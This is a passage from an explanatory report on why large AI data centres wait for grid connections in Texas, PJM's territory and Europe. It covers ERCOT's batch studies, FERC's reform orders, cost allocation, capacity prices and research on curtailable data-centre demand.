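In the load study, engineers add the data centre's 500 MW to a computer model of the grid, usually at an hour of peak demand, and calculate how much power each line would carry. They then repeat the calculation with one line or transformer missing, because the grid has to survive the loss of any single component. Suppose two identical lines, each with a capacity of 600 MW, together carry 500 MW to an area. The data centre would raise that to 1,000 MW, or 500 MW per line, which is within the limit. But if one line failed, the other would have to carry all 1,000 MW. The data centre therefore needs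 a third line, even though the existing two could supply it on almost every day of the year.

ERCOT also needs a dynamic model, which describes how the site's equipment behaves during the first seconds of a disturbance. The model should show whether the data centre would disconnect from the grid, as data centres in Virginia did. ERCOT (2026) told state regulators in August that it had reviewed 290 models and found about 18% acceptable at the first attempt. Developers who don't correct a faulty model within 24 days lose their place in the batch.

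The study gives each project an allocation in megawatts for every year from 2028 to 2032, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive. For example, a 500 MW project might receive 100 MW in 2028 and the rest in 2031, when a new line is finished. Projects that had already passed certain earlier studies keep the capacity those studies gave them.

Developers often have to commit money before they know the result. The most advanced projects in Batch Zero must attest that they have ordered equipment with long delivery times, hired contractors and found a customer for the computing, and ERCOT can ask for purchase orders and contracts as proof. The required financial security is $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for 500 MW. That is a lot for a speculator but only about 1.4% of the $1.8 billion or more that the site's own electrical equipment would cost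 at Bontigui and colleagues' prices.

Even a finished site needs ERCOT's approval to switch on. On 3 August 2026 Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a connection, and ERCOT stopped approving large ones. Seventeen large data centres and cryptocurrency mines, with a combined planned demand of 6,608 MW, had completed every other step. ERCOT is due to file its audit report on 10 December, and state regulators meet a week later. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that the first group won't move forward until mid-December.

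A project that entered Batch Zero in July 2026 could therefore receive its first power about 18 months later, at the start of 2028, but could wait until 2032 for its full allocation. A developer that missed the deadline must wait for the next batch. If the study for that batch also takes nine months, the results will arrive in spring 2028.

### Too few power plants at peak hours

A shortage of power plants, of transmission lines, or of engineers and equipment can delay a 500 MW site. These shortages have different remedies, though people often describe all of them as a lack of electricity. For example, a new power plant doesn't help a site whose local lines are full.

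Grid operators need enough power plants to meet demand in its highest hour, often on a very hot afternoon or very cold morning. They count each plant at less than its full capacity because it may be unavailable when they need it. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the percentages that PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes Northern Virginia, uses. The last column of the table applies them to a 500 MW data centre, excluding the reserve that operators add.

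| Type of plant | Share counted at peak | Capacity needed for 500 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 95% | 526 MW |
| Coal | 84% | 595 MW |
| Gas | 78% | 641 MW |
| Onshore wind | 34% | 1,471 MW |
| Solar | 13% | 3,846 MW |

The capacity of American power plants grew by 172 GW between 2010 and the mid-2020s, to 1,318 GW. When CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole fleet, the growth disappeared, because wind and solar had replaced coal. CSIS acknowledges that the calculation is rough, since each region would use different percentages. But it explains how a country can keep building power plants and still have little spare power when supply is tightest. New plants also have to replace retiring ones before they can serve new customers.

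The grid operator PJM failed in 2025 to buy as much future capacity as it expected to need, according to Works in Progress, and another operator, ERCOT, forecasts a shortfall in the summer of 2028. Gas plants could fill much of the gap, but turbine makers have long backlogs. CSIS estimated in 2025 that a plant with turbines ordered then was unlikely to run before 2030.

Power plants also queue for grid connections, which worsens this shortage and can delay power for data centres. PJM's electricity suppliers paid $14.7 billion in a 2025 auction to secure enough capacity, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Works in Progress reports that the cost would have been 63% lower if PJM had connected just 30% of the renewable projects that had waited five years or more.

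### Too little transmission

A region may have enough power plants but still be unable to deliver their output to a particular site, a problem operators call congestion. When the lines from cheap plants are full, operators have to run more expensive plants closer to the customers. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost American customers $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before.

Load studies often show that the grid needs a new line, which takes far longer to build than a data centre. The utility has to choose a route, obtain land and permits, and persuade regulators that customers should pay for it. In a survey of power plant developers cited by Works in Progress, transmission construction was the most common cause of delay, and data centres that need new lines go through the same process.

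### Slow studies and scarce equipment

The old process in Texas could handle 40 to 50 projects, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close*. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, received 225 requests in 2025. Billo (2026), who runs ERCOT's interconnection department, told its board in *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* that it received another 198 in the first three months of 2026. Hiring more engineers would help, but each study also depends on assumptions about which other projects will go ahead.

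The substation for a 500 MW site needs large transformers and switchgear (circuit breakers and switches). Large transformers are built to order, and few factories can make them. In 2025 buyers commonly waited two to four years for one, and high-voltage circuit breakers could take nearly as long. Modern Power Systems, reporting on International Energy Agency (IEA) work, still lists transformers and gas turbines among the shortages holding back AI data centres in 2026.

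These delays can overlap. If a developer orders a transformer on the day it applies for a connection and the transformer takes three years to arrive, a nine-month study adds nothing to the total wait. If the developer waits for the study's result before ordering, the total is three years and nine months. Large companies can afford to order early and use the equipment elsewhere if a project fails. Ordering early is much riskier for a smaller developer.

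### Speculative and duplicate requests

In October 2025, data centres with a combined demand of 143.5 GW were seeking connections in Texas, according to Works in Progress. The record peak demand on ERCOT's entire grid was about 86 GW. ABC13 gives 85.5 GW in August 2023, and Works in Progress gives 85.9 GW a year later. The queue has since grown much longer. The next table counts large loads of all kinds, using ERCOT's board papers and Vegas's presentation. The first two rows come from ERCOT's *System Planning and Weatherization Update* (2025).

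| Date | Large loads seeking connection in Texas |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 63 GW |
| November 2025 | 226 GW |
| End of March 2026 | about 410 GW |
| Late May 2026 | about 438 GW |
| June 2026 | about 474 GW |

Data centres accounted for about 90% of the June total, or roughly 427 GW, which is five times the record peak. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* reports that ERCOT officials cautioned the board against reading too much into the total. Requests from a single utility can also change it substantially. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes the jump past 410 GW to a batch of requests that came through Oncor, which serves the Dallas area.

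The queue grew so quickly partly because joining it was easy. Companies only had to fill out an information form, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A developer with no customer and no financing could request 500 MW in the hope of selling the site once it had a place in the queue. Even a serious company may apply to several utilities because it doesn't know which will be quickest. If it files the same 500 MW project with five utilities, 2,500 MW appears in the queues. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* reports suspicions that large technology companies were doing this, and no standard disclosure rules existed to reveal it.

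These requests slow down the serious ones, even if nobody ever builds the projects behind them. Suppose ERCOT studies project A and finds that it needs a new line. Engineers then study project B, next in the queue, on the assumption that the line will exist. If A withdraws, nobody builds the line for it, and engineers may have to study B again. B's developer may then have to pay for the line, and if B withdraws too, project C needs a new study. Long waits and uncertain costs encourage developers to make more backup requests, which lengthens the queue further.

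In the best-documented example, which comes from the queue for power plants, a new study raised the cost of network upgrades for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million when the wind farm was already operating. Studying projects in groups reduces the problem, because one withdrawal changes the total less and the remaining projects share the cost of major lines. But many projects in a group can still withdraw together, so the problem remains.

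### How much of the queue gets built?

Power plant developers have withdrawn 72% of the grid connection requests they submitted since 2000, according to Works in Progress. Almost 40% of the withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came during the first major study, when developers learn what the grid upgrades will cost.

The record for data centres is much shorter. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an anonymous website that compiles ERCOT's figures, reports that by March 2026 large loads totalling 9,042 MW had approval to switch on, and ERCOT had observed 3,883 MW in operation. Most requests in the 439 GW queue in May were less than a year old, so the share in operation, 0.9%, isn't a completion rate.

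ERCOT's queue held about 38 GW of requests in 2022. More than three years later, ERCOT had approved 9,042 MW, and 3,883 MW was operating. Even if all the approved projects were already in the queue in 2022, those amounts would be only about 24% and 10% of the capacity requested by then. Some of the rest may still be built. Approved sites also take years to reach full demand as their owners install more servers, which probably explains part of the gap between approved and operating capacity.

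Batch Zero is a further test of how serious the requests are. Vegas's presentation gives a preliminary count from late July:

| Status | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible, with capacity from earlier studies | 150 | 65 GW |
| Eligible, status undecided | 49 | 25 GW |
| Eligible, capacity to be decided by the new study | 127 | 114 GW |
| Excluded for lack of a dynamic model | 47 | 20 GW |
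| Excluded for lack of an earlier study | 315 | 274 GW |

Around 40% of the capacity passed this first filter. The eligible total of about 205 GW is still more than twice the record peak, and the audit may reduce it further. Exclusion doesn't prove that a project is speculative, because some developers may have applied too late to complete a study.

If developers withdrew 72% of the data centre capacity in the June queue, the remaining capacity, about 120 GW, would still be more than Texas has ever used at once. ABC13 reports that ERCOT forecasts a peak of 367.8 GW in 2032, which is 282 GW above the record. That increase is about twelve times the 23 GW of new generating capacity that Latitude Media reports Texas added between 2024 and 2025.

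Vegas lists 1,949 requests to connect power plants and batteries in Texas, totalling 463 GW, slightly more than the data centres are asking for. But developers will withdraw many of these requests too, and most of the capacity is solar and batteries. At PJM's percentages, the 287 GW of solar, wind and gas plants in the queue would count as only 98 GW at peak. Texas would use different percentages, and the 171 GW of batteries would add something, but only until they ran out of charge.

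### Northern Virginia and Texas

Data centres in Northern Virginia, the world's largest market for them, can wait up to seven years for a grid connection, according to CSIS. Companies keep applying because the area has exceptional fibre-optic connections and is close to many users and other data centres. CSIS expects the region to host 20 GW or more by 2030.

PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes Northern Virginia, is short of both power plants and transmission. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites a PJM forecast that peak demand across its territory will grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW of that. It also cites industry groups that see intense pressure for new transmission lines in Northern Virginia, where much of the demand is concentrated. The connection process is also less uniform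 than in Texas. PJM's tariff, the document that sets its terms of service, has no standard application and study procedure for large loads, and FERC has told PJM to justify that or propose changes.

Texas has been quicker to connect power plants, because it lets them join before all the network upgrades are complete if they accept cuts to their output when lines are full. It also has plenty of land and fewer permitting obstacles. These advantages attracted so many data centres that the study process became a bottleneck. Henry wrote in *Large Load Update*, after an October 2025 meeting, that most large loads in the queue wanted to start by the second quarter of 2028. Many of them will probably have to start late or with less power than they requested, because the Batch Zero transmission plan will come out only a few months before that date.

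Local politics can stop a project in either state, even if the grid can supply it. A month after Abbott's order, the board of Loudoun County, at the centre of the Virginia market, voted to pause new data centre applications, according to a September DCD headline.

### Europe

More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide are stalled in connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. This total combines power plants, storage and large customers, so it doesn't show how much data centre demand is waiting. European countries have run into the same shortages as the United States, some of them earlier.

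In Ireland, data centres use more than a fifth of all metered electricity, and most of them are around Dublin. The grid operator, EirGrid, indicated in 2022 that new data centres in the Dublin area were unlikely to get a connection before 2028. The country had too little spare generating capacity, and the lines into Dublin were under strain.

In the Netherlands the main cause of delay is a lack of network capacity. By 2025 grid companies had declared the network full for large new customers in much of the country, and more than 10,000 businesses were waiting for a new or larger connection. Data centres there compete for capacity with factories that want to replace gas with electricity.

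Britain's experience is closer to that of Texas. Ofgem, the energy regulator, reported that the queue for new demand grew from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. That is almost three times Britain's peak demand of about 45 GW, compared with more than five times peak demand in Texas a year later. Ofgem suspected that many of the requests were speculative.

The Nordic countries have attracted developers with cheap, low-carbon electricity and a cool climate. Worldwide demand is likely to keep growing, and the IEA's World Energy Outlook of November 2026 warned that data centres could double their electricity use by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). The pipeline of planned projects is growing dramatically in many places (IEA, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*), but developers won't complete all of them.

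## How are regulators and grid operators changing the rules?

### Federal and state authority

The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides authority over American electricity between the federal government and the states. FERC, the federal regulator, oversees wholesale sales, in which a power plant sells to a utility, and transmission between states. States oversee retail sales, in which a utility sells to the customer who uses the electricity, and decide where companies may build power plants.

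A power plant that joins the transmission grid to sell wholesale falls under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which has long required a standard connection process. Jurisdiction over a 500 MW data centre is less clear because it connects directly to transmission lines, which FERC regulates, but normally buys electricity at retail, which the state regulates. Texas mostly avoids this problem because its main grid has few links to other states, so FERC has little authority over ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. The state can therefore write the rules for both transmission connections and retail sales.

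### The Energy Secretary's proposal and FERC's orders

On 23 October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to standardise how large loads connect to the transmission grid. According to White & Case, a law firm, the proposal covered loads above 20 MW and would have made each customer pay 100% of the cost of the network upgrades it needed. PJM (2025) warned that a centralised process would add costs and delays, and could slow the connection of power plants. PJM also wanted utilities to stay involved in connection studies, because they own the lines and know them best.

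FERC chose to work region by region. On 18 June 2026 it sent separate orders to the six grid operators it regulates: PJM, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the Midcontinent operator MISO, and the operators for California, New York and New England. Each had 60 days to defend its tariff or propose changes. FERC listed five areas for reform:

- faster and clearer application and study procedures
- protection against shifting costs to other transmission customers, with more openness about those costs
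- rules for data centres that share a site with a power plant
- new transmission services for customers that can reduce their demand
- a process for studying power plants together with large loads nearby

FERC's orders suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer connected at more than 69 kV with a peak of at least 50 MW, a higher threshold than Wright proposed. FERC left retail rates and the siting of power plants to the states. The orders did less than the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). But FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to find them, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026). FERC also left Wright's proposal open for regions without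 a grid operator, which include much of the Southeast.

The operators could ask for up to 90 extra days to prepare their reforms, which is why the main proposals arrived in mid-November.

### FERC rejects most of PJM's plan

PJM's capacity auction for the year starting in June 2027 fell 6.6 GW short of its reliability requirement, according to a June order (FERC, 2026). PJM's independent market monitor wanted large loads to wait in a queue until there were enough power plants and transmission to serve them. It asked FERC to establish that PJM could refuse loads it couldn't serve, but FERC denied the complaint, RTO Insider reports.

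PJM's board preferred to connect data centres at once and cut their supply first in a shortage. Under the plan it filed on 13 August 2026, a new large customer could bring its own new power plants or have PJM buy capacity on its behalf. PJM would put any demand not covered in these ways on Interim Resource Adequacy Service. PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) explains that customers on this service would have to reduce their demand or switch to backup generators under specific, limited circumstances.

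For example, a 500 MW data centre might pay for a new 385 MW gas plant. At PJM's 78% rating for gas, the plant would cover about 300 MW, leaving 200 MW open to cuts. According to POWER Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*, PJM would have cut that 200 MW before using its existing demand-response programmes, which pay other customers to use less.

FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October, on the grounds that it intruded on state authority and appeared to discriminate against some customers (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The first objection probably arose because PJM would have required local utilities to put uncovered customers on the interim service, and states normally set the terms of retail service. FERC kept two small parts of the plan, according to *Strike Two* (Marcellus Drilling News,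 2026).

FERC accepts curtailment in principle. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to create three new services for data centres connected at the same point as a power plant. The first is firm service up to a fixed limit. The second is non-firm service, which PJM can cut first. The third is non-firm until the network upgrades are finished, then becomes ordinary firm service.

A 500 MW data centre beside a 400 MW plant could buy 100 MW of firm service. If the plant failed, the data centre would have to cut its demand to 100 MW unless it had also bought non-firm service. According to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026), a customer that twice fails to follow an order to cut its demand loses the new services, and any customer that takes more grid power than it has reserved pays twice the firm rate. PJM proposed to start these services on 1 June 2029, but FERC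 urged it to consider an earlier date.

### Faster studies and earlier power

SPP, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has gone furthest in speeding up connections. In January 2026, FERC approved SPP's 90-day study process for large loads. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) describes a parallel process for power plants built to serve those loads. A plant's output must match the nearby load's forecast hourly demand, so little surplus power flows onto the rest of the grid and the plant should need fewer network upgrades.

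SPP also offers non-firm service for up to seven years while transmission upgrades are under way, because a quick study doesn't shorten construction. Suppose a data centre can finish its own substation in two years but needs a new line that will take six. With non-firm service, it could start after two years instead of six, but it would have to accept supply cuts for the four years until the line is finished. The value of those four years depends on how often SPP cuts the supply and for how long. According to Climate Solutions Law (2026), the service began on 1 July 2026, and SPP is working on a minimum speed at which customers must reduce their demand.

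Under PJM's November proposal, large loads and power plants would go through a single year-long review together, Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. For example, if engineers separately study a 500 MW data centre and a 500 MW power plant two substations apart, they may find that each needs a new line, one to bring power in and the other to carry it out. If they study the two together, they can account for most of the plant's power going to the data centre, and may find that one or both lines are unnecessary. The data centre would still need another supply when the plant was out of service, unless it agreed to reduce its demand.

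PJM has also opened a temporary fast track for power plants. It accepts up to ten requests a year from projects that add at least 250 MW and can start operating within three years. The developer must control the whole site and put down $500,000 for the study plus $15,000 per megawatt, or $4.25 million for a 250 MW plant. Ten plants of the minimum size would add 2.5 GW before PJM discounted their capacity, compared with the 6.6 GW shortfall.

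| Grid operator | Change | Duration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPP | Study of large loads | 90 days | Approved January 2026 |
| SPP | Non-firm service during upgrades | Up to 7 years | In effect since July 2026 |
| PJM | Fast track for power plants | About 10 months from request to contract | Open since 31 July 2026 |
| PJM | Joint review of loads and plants | One year | Proposed November 2026 |
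| ERCOT | Study of large loads in batches | About 9 months for the first batch | Results due April 2027 |

The Texas Public Utility Commission adopted its own connection standards on 18 September 2026. They carry out Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law that requires developers to disclose similar connection requests elsewhere in Texas and pay at least $100,000 for the initial study. According to *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026), the commission softened its March draft by removing a non-refundable connection fee and giving developers more time to meet the milestones for switching on.

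Removing the fee makes speculation cheaper. A $25 million deposit refunded after two years costs a developer about $4 million in interest at 8% a year, while a non-refundable fee of the same size would cost the full $25 million. However, a high fee would also penalise a serious developer whose project failed because the grid study showed it needed an expensive new line.

Five of the six grid operators under FERC had submitted reforms by 19 November (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). Their circumstances differ widely. California's operator told FERC in July that it had over 2.5 GW more than its reliability standard required and expected data centre demand to grow by only 1.8 GW by 2030. New England had not yet seen much growth, but its operator still planned to require large loads to bring new generation. MISO planned a quick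 route for power plants that serve a data centre on the same site and never send power to the wider grid. FERC normally has 60 days to act on a proposed tariff change, so the first decisions could come by mid-January 2027.

### Who pays for new lines?

Utilities usually recover the cost of major transmission lines through charges on all their customers. If a utility builds a $300 million line for a data centre that never opens, other customers may have to pay for the line. These costs can be large compared with a utility's existing business. AES Ohio, for example, forecasts more than 6.3 GW of new demand by 2032, which would nearly triple its current peak.

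Consumer advocates from five states argued that FERC's June order to PJM failed to address who should pay for network upgrades (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). FERC had asked for clearer information on costs and a standard agreement for recovering them, but had not adopted Wright's proposal that large customers pay for every upgrade. It also said that states were responsible for preventing unfair cost shifts among retail customers.

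Some utilities already sign such agreements with individual data centres. FERC approved one between Amazon and PECO, the Philadelphia utility, in November 2025 and five more for Commonwealth Edison, which serves the Chicago area, in March 2026. The customer typically promises the utility a minimum amount of transmission revenue and provides financial security in case it fails to pay. If the customer promises $20 million a year but uses only enough power to be charged $12 million, it owes the other $8 million. If it leaves early, it pays a termination fee.

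How well these agreements protect other customers depends on what each utility negotiates. FERC commissioner Judy Chang has warned that individually negotiated contracts may not be enough. A standard contract would also help developers, who would know the terms before choosing a site.

States can impose similar terms through retail rates. In July 2025, Ohio's utility commission required new data centres served by AEP Ohio (a different utility from AES Ohio) to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A 500 MW data centre that used only 200 MW would pay for 425 MW. This protects other customers if the data centre grows more slowly than planned, but makes it more expensive for developers to reserve capacity years before they can fill a building with chips.

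Developers often accept paying the costs they cause, but object to rules that apply only to data centres. A new factory with the same demand at the same hours would need the same lines and power plants. In 2025, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, criticised an earlier version of PJM's curtailment plan as discriminatory. Consumer advocates can respond that data centres account for nearly all the growth in peak demand that PJM forecasts up to 2030. Some rules for large new customers will therefore mainly affect data centres, even if they apply equally to factories.

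### Capacity prices

Data centres can also raise other customers' bills through the market for power plants. In its capacity auctions, PJM pays plants to be available when demand is highest. The total cost jumped from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion for the year starting in June 2025, then rose to $16.1 billion and $16.4 billion for the next two years. A price cap kept the total down. The $16.1 billion auction would have cost $19.3 billion under the price curve PJM had first proposed.

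A small shortage can cause a large increase in total cost because every plant selected in an area receives the same price, even if it would have accepted much less. PJM's July 2026 auction secured 138,318 MW for the year starting in June 2028, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* (2026). At that volume, each extra $10 per megawatt per day adds about $505 million a year to the total.

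Suppose existing customers need 130,000 MW of capacity at $100 per megawatt per day, for which they pay $4.7 billion a year. If new data centres add 5,000 MW and the price rises to $300, the data centres pay $0.55 billion a year for their own capacity, but the existing customers' bill triples to $14.2 billion. Existing customers would therefore pay about 95% of the increase in the total bill, even with data centres paying for all the capacity they use.

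This is a strong argument for keeping new large loads out of the regular auction, as PJM proposed in its rejected plan. New England's grid operator is considering a similar change, which would exclude these loads from the requirement that helps set the auction price.

Data centres' share of the real increase is disputed. PJM's market monitor estimates that existing and forecast data centre demand added $23.1 billion to the cost of the three auctions after the $2.2 billion one, or about half their total. That includes $6.5 billion for the year starting in June 2027. The monitor compared the actual auctions with hypothetical ones that left out all of this demand. Without it, some owners might have closed their power plants or built fewer new ones, so the true effect could be smaller.

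Works in Progress attributed more than half the cost of the $14.7 billion auction to slow connections for power plants. This and the monitor's estimate can both be right, because when supply is tight, either removing some demand or adding some supply can lower the price sharply. The shares of the cost attributed to each can therefore add up to more than 100%.

PJM also planned a special purchase, called the reliability backstop, to get new power plants built for large loads. PJM would offer 15-year contracts and charge the cost to utilities, and state regulators would then have to make sure that data centres paid, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM targets data centre demand with 6GW backstop auction*. A utility risks still being charged for a plant's contract if a data centre in its forecast never opens.

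PJM had planned to take offers from 30 September to 21 October 2026, but postponed the purchase after FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). In October, the Energy Department recommended tracking whether each data centre project opened, shrank or failed, so that PJM could charge the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

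Utilities then lowered their forecasts of large loads. *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) cites an estimate by analysts at the investment bank Jefferies that the purchase could now be as small as 630 MW, down from an initial target of 6,800 MW. If the new forecasts are right, customers would have paid for a great deal of unnecessary capacity for 15 years under the original plan. But if the forecasts are too low, PJM will buy too little and its shortage will get worse.

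### Auctions for grid access

A grid operator could also auction places in the connection queue. If an area had 500 MW to spare, developers would bid for it, and the operator could use the proceeds to pay for upgrades or reduce other customers' bills. Speculators would have to pay for their places, and the capacity would go to whoever valued early power most.

AI companies would probably win most auctions for spare grid capacity, since their chips lose value quickly and a year's delay is expensive. Factories and public services might then struggle to connect, even where governments considered them more important. To bid sensibly, developers would need to know how much power the grid could deliver and when, so at least a basic grid study would have to come first. An auction would not add capacity unless the operator spent the proceeds on new lines.

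### Ireland's rules for new data centres

Ireland has adopted a stricter version of the approach that FERC rejected in PJM. In December 2025, its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, decided that large new data centres must provide generation or storage to match the grid capacity they request. This can be on site or nearby, and must take part in the electricity market so that it can help supply the rest of the country. After a transition period of several years, the data centres must also match 80% of their annual electricity use with output from new renewable projects in Ireland.

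One national regulator could impose all of this because Ireland has no split between federal and state authority. The policy made it possible again for data centres around Dublin to connect to the grid, after new connections had nearly stopped. But a developer there now has to finance a power plant or a large battery as well as a data centre, and gas turbines have long delivery times.

### Are waits getting shorter?

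It is too early to tell whether the American reforms have shortened waits. SPP's 90-day study process is less than a year old and its non-firm service started in July, while large transformers alone can take years to arrive. A fair test would compare the time from application to first power for similar projects before and after the change. No grid operator appears to have published such a comparison.

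There is better evidence that financial commitments shorten queues. After Ohio approved its minimum payments, AEP Ohio reported that data centre requests in its area had fallen from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some companies that left may have been serious developers who moved to places with easier terms, so the fall doesn't show how much of the original demand was speculative. Engineers have fewer projects to study, but the remaining 13 GW will still need power plants, substations and lines.

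## Could flexible data centres use capacity the grid already has?

Non-firm service connects a data centre sooner, but is attractive only if the cuts are rare and short. They may well be, because utilities build power plants and lines for the few hours of the year when demand is highest. A grid's load factor, its average demand divided by its peak demand, measures how much of that equipment is in use. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) calculated load factors of 43% to 61% for 22 American grid regions, with an average of 53%. A new customer that stayed off the grid in the busiest hours could, in principle, run on existing equipment.

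### The Duke study

Norris and colleagues used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for regions that account for 95% of the country's summer peak. They assumed that each grid could serve as much demand as its record for the same season. They then added a new load that draws constant power all year, and calculated for every hour how far total demand would exceed the record:

Cut = existing demand + new load − seasonal record

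A negative result means no cut. The curtailment rate is the year's total cuts divided by the energy the new load would use if it ran at full power all year. For each region, the team increased the new load until the average rate over the nine years reached a chosen limit.

| Curtailment limit | New load | Hours a year with any cut | Hours with a cut above 25% | Hours with a cut above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
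| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 35 | 12 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 71 | 22 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 142 | 43 |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 721 | 204 |

The 76 GW in the first row is about 10% of national peak demand. At the 0.5% limit, PJM could take 18 GW, MISO 15 GW, and ERCOT and SPP about 10 GW each.

Grids keep reserve plants beyond their record demand, so the true headroom could be larger than the study estimates. But the study also leaves out transmission limits and the time power plants need to start up or change their output, which could reduce the headroom. Norris and colleagues call their result a first-order estimate and warn that the country will still need new plants and lines.

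### Why 0.25% is not a 22-hour shutdown

The 0.25% limit applies to energy and is equivalent to about 22 hours of full shutdown a year. Most of the cuts are partial, so they are spread over more hours. Suppose a grid's record demand is 100 GW and developers add 10 GW of data centres. On a hot afternoon, existing demand over five hours is 92, 95, 98, 96 and 91 GW. To keep the total at 100 GW, the data centres have to cut 2, 5, 8, 6 and 1 GW. These cuts total 22 gigawatt-hours, the same energy as a full shutdown lasting 2.2 hours, but they last five hours and the data centres never stop completely.

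For a 500 MW data centre, 0.25% of a year's electricity use at full load is 10,950 megawatt-hours. Spread over the 85 hours in the Duke results, the average cut is 129 MW, or 26% of full load. Cuts last 1.7 hours on average, which implies around 50 a year.

Some cuts are much deeper than the average. In the hour of a region's record demand, existing customers used all the capacity the study allows, so the new load would have had to drop to zero. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) examines this problem with a model from EPRI, the utilities' research institute. The model covers 16 regions and calculates hour by hour how to run power plants, storage and the lines between regions. The table gives national averages, except in the last column.

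| New load | Energy cut | Hours with a cut | Deepest cut | Longest cut in any region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 GW | Under 0.1% | 16 | 79% | 8 hours |
| 75 GW | 0.2% | 62 | 88% | 15 hours |
| 100 GW | 0.5% | 146 | 97% | 43 hours |
| 150 GW | 1.5% | 459 | 98% | 137 hours |

The energy figures are very close to Duke's, but even at 50 GW, 14 of the 16 regions need a cut of more than 90% in at least one hour. A contract that specifies only a percentage of annual energy would therefore leave out how deeply the data centre must be able to cut its power use in a single hour.

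Running existing power plants harder, instead of building new ones, also raises the wholesale price others pay for energy, by 4% with 75 GW of new load and by 28% with 150 GW.

### Local lines, shared slack and long shortages

*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) used a utility's real transmission data to test how much congestion would matter for a 500 MW data centre at each of six possible sites in PJM. Two sites could supply the full load at all times. Three could supply only 314 to 326 MW at all times and would need cuts in 7 to 13 hours a year, none lasting more than five hours. The worst site could supply only 154 MW at all times and would need 35 hours of cuts a year, including one lasting 16 hours.

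Brancucci and colleagues conclude that such a data centre could reach full power in about two years, three to five years sooner than usual, if it also secured its own generating capacity. Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication. The result is still good evidence, at least in one utility's territory, against the claim that local congestion makes flexibility useless. Deferring computing work can also help when a line fails. In simulations reported in *N-1 Security constrained Hosting Capacity Assessment for Ultra Large-scale Data Center* (2026), deferral cut the demand of very large data centres by 16 to 20% in the critical hour, so the same lines could support bigger sites.

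Competition for the spare capacity is a harder problem. Brancucci and colleagues tested the sites one at a time, but a second data centre nearby would use some of the same capacity. Even with a 1% limit, Duke's estimate for PJM is 24 GW, less than the 30 GW of data centre growth that PJM forecasts by 2030. For ERCOT, the estimate is 15 GW, compared with the 205 GW eligible for Batch Zero.

Developers also plan to build too much in some regions. Johnson and colleagues compared the best locations for 49 GW of new data centres with the locations companies have announced. The region that includes Virginia has about 13 GW of announced demand but would receive less than 4 GW in the best arrangement. With the announced locations and no new power plants, data centres there would go without 2% of the energy they need, in 88 events totalling more than 550 hours a year.

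Shortages that last for days need different equipment from short peaks. A four-hour battery can cover peak demand on a hot evening but not the 43-hour cut in the model's 100 GW case. Johnson and colleagues used weather from only one year, 2024, so a severe cold spell could bring longer cuts. They describe their headroom estimates as upper bounds. However, they also assumed that no region had spare generating capacity in 2024, which would make the estimates too low for any region that did.

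### Field trials

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the first field trial, on 256 NVIDIA A100 GPUs at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. It tested software from Emerald AI, the start-up where most of the team worked. Each computing job had a label for how much it could slow down over three to six hours, either not at all or by up to 10%, 25% or 50%. To save power, the software capped the GPUs, paused jobs or moved them to fewer GPUs.

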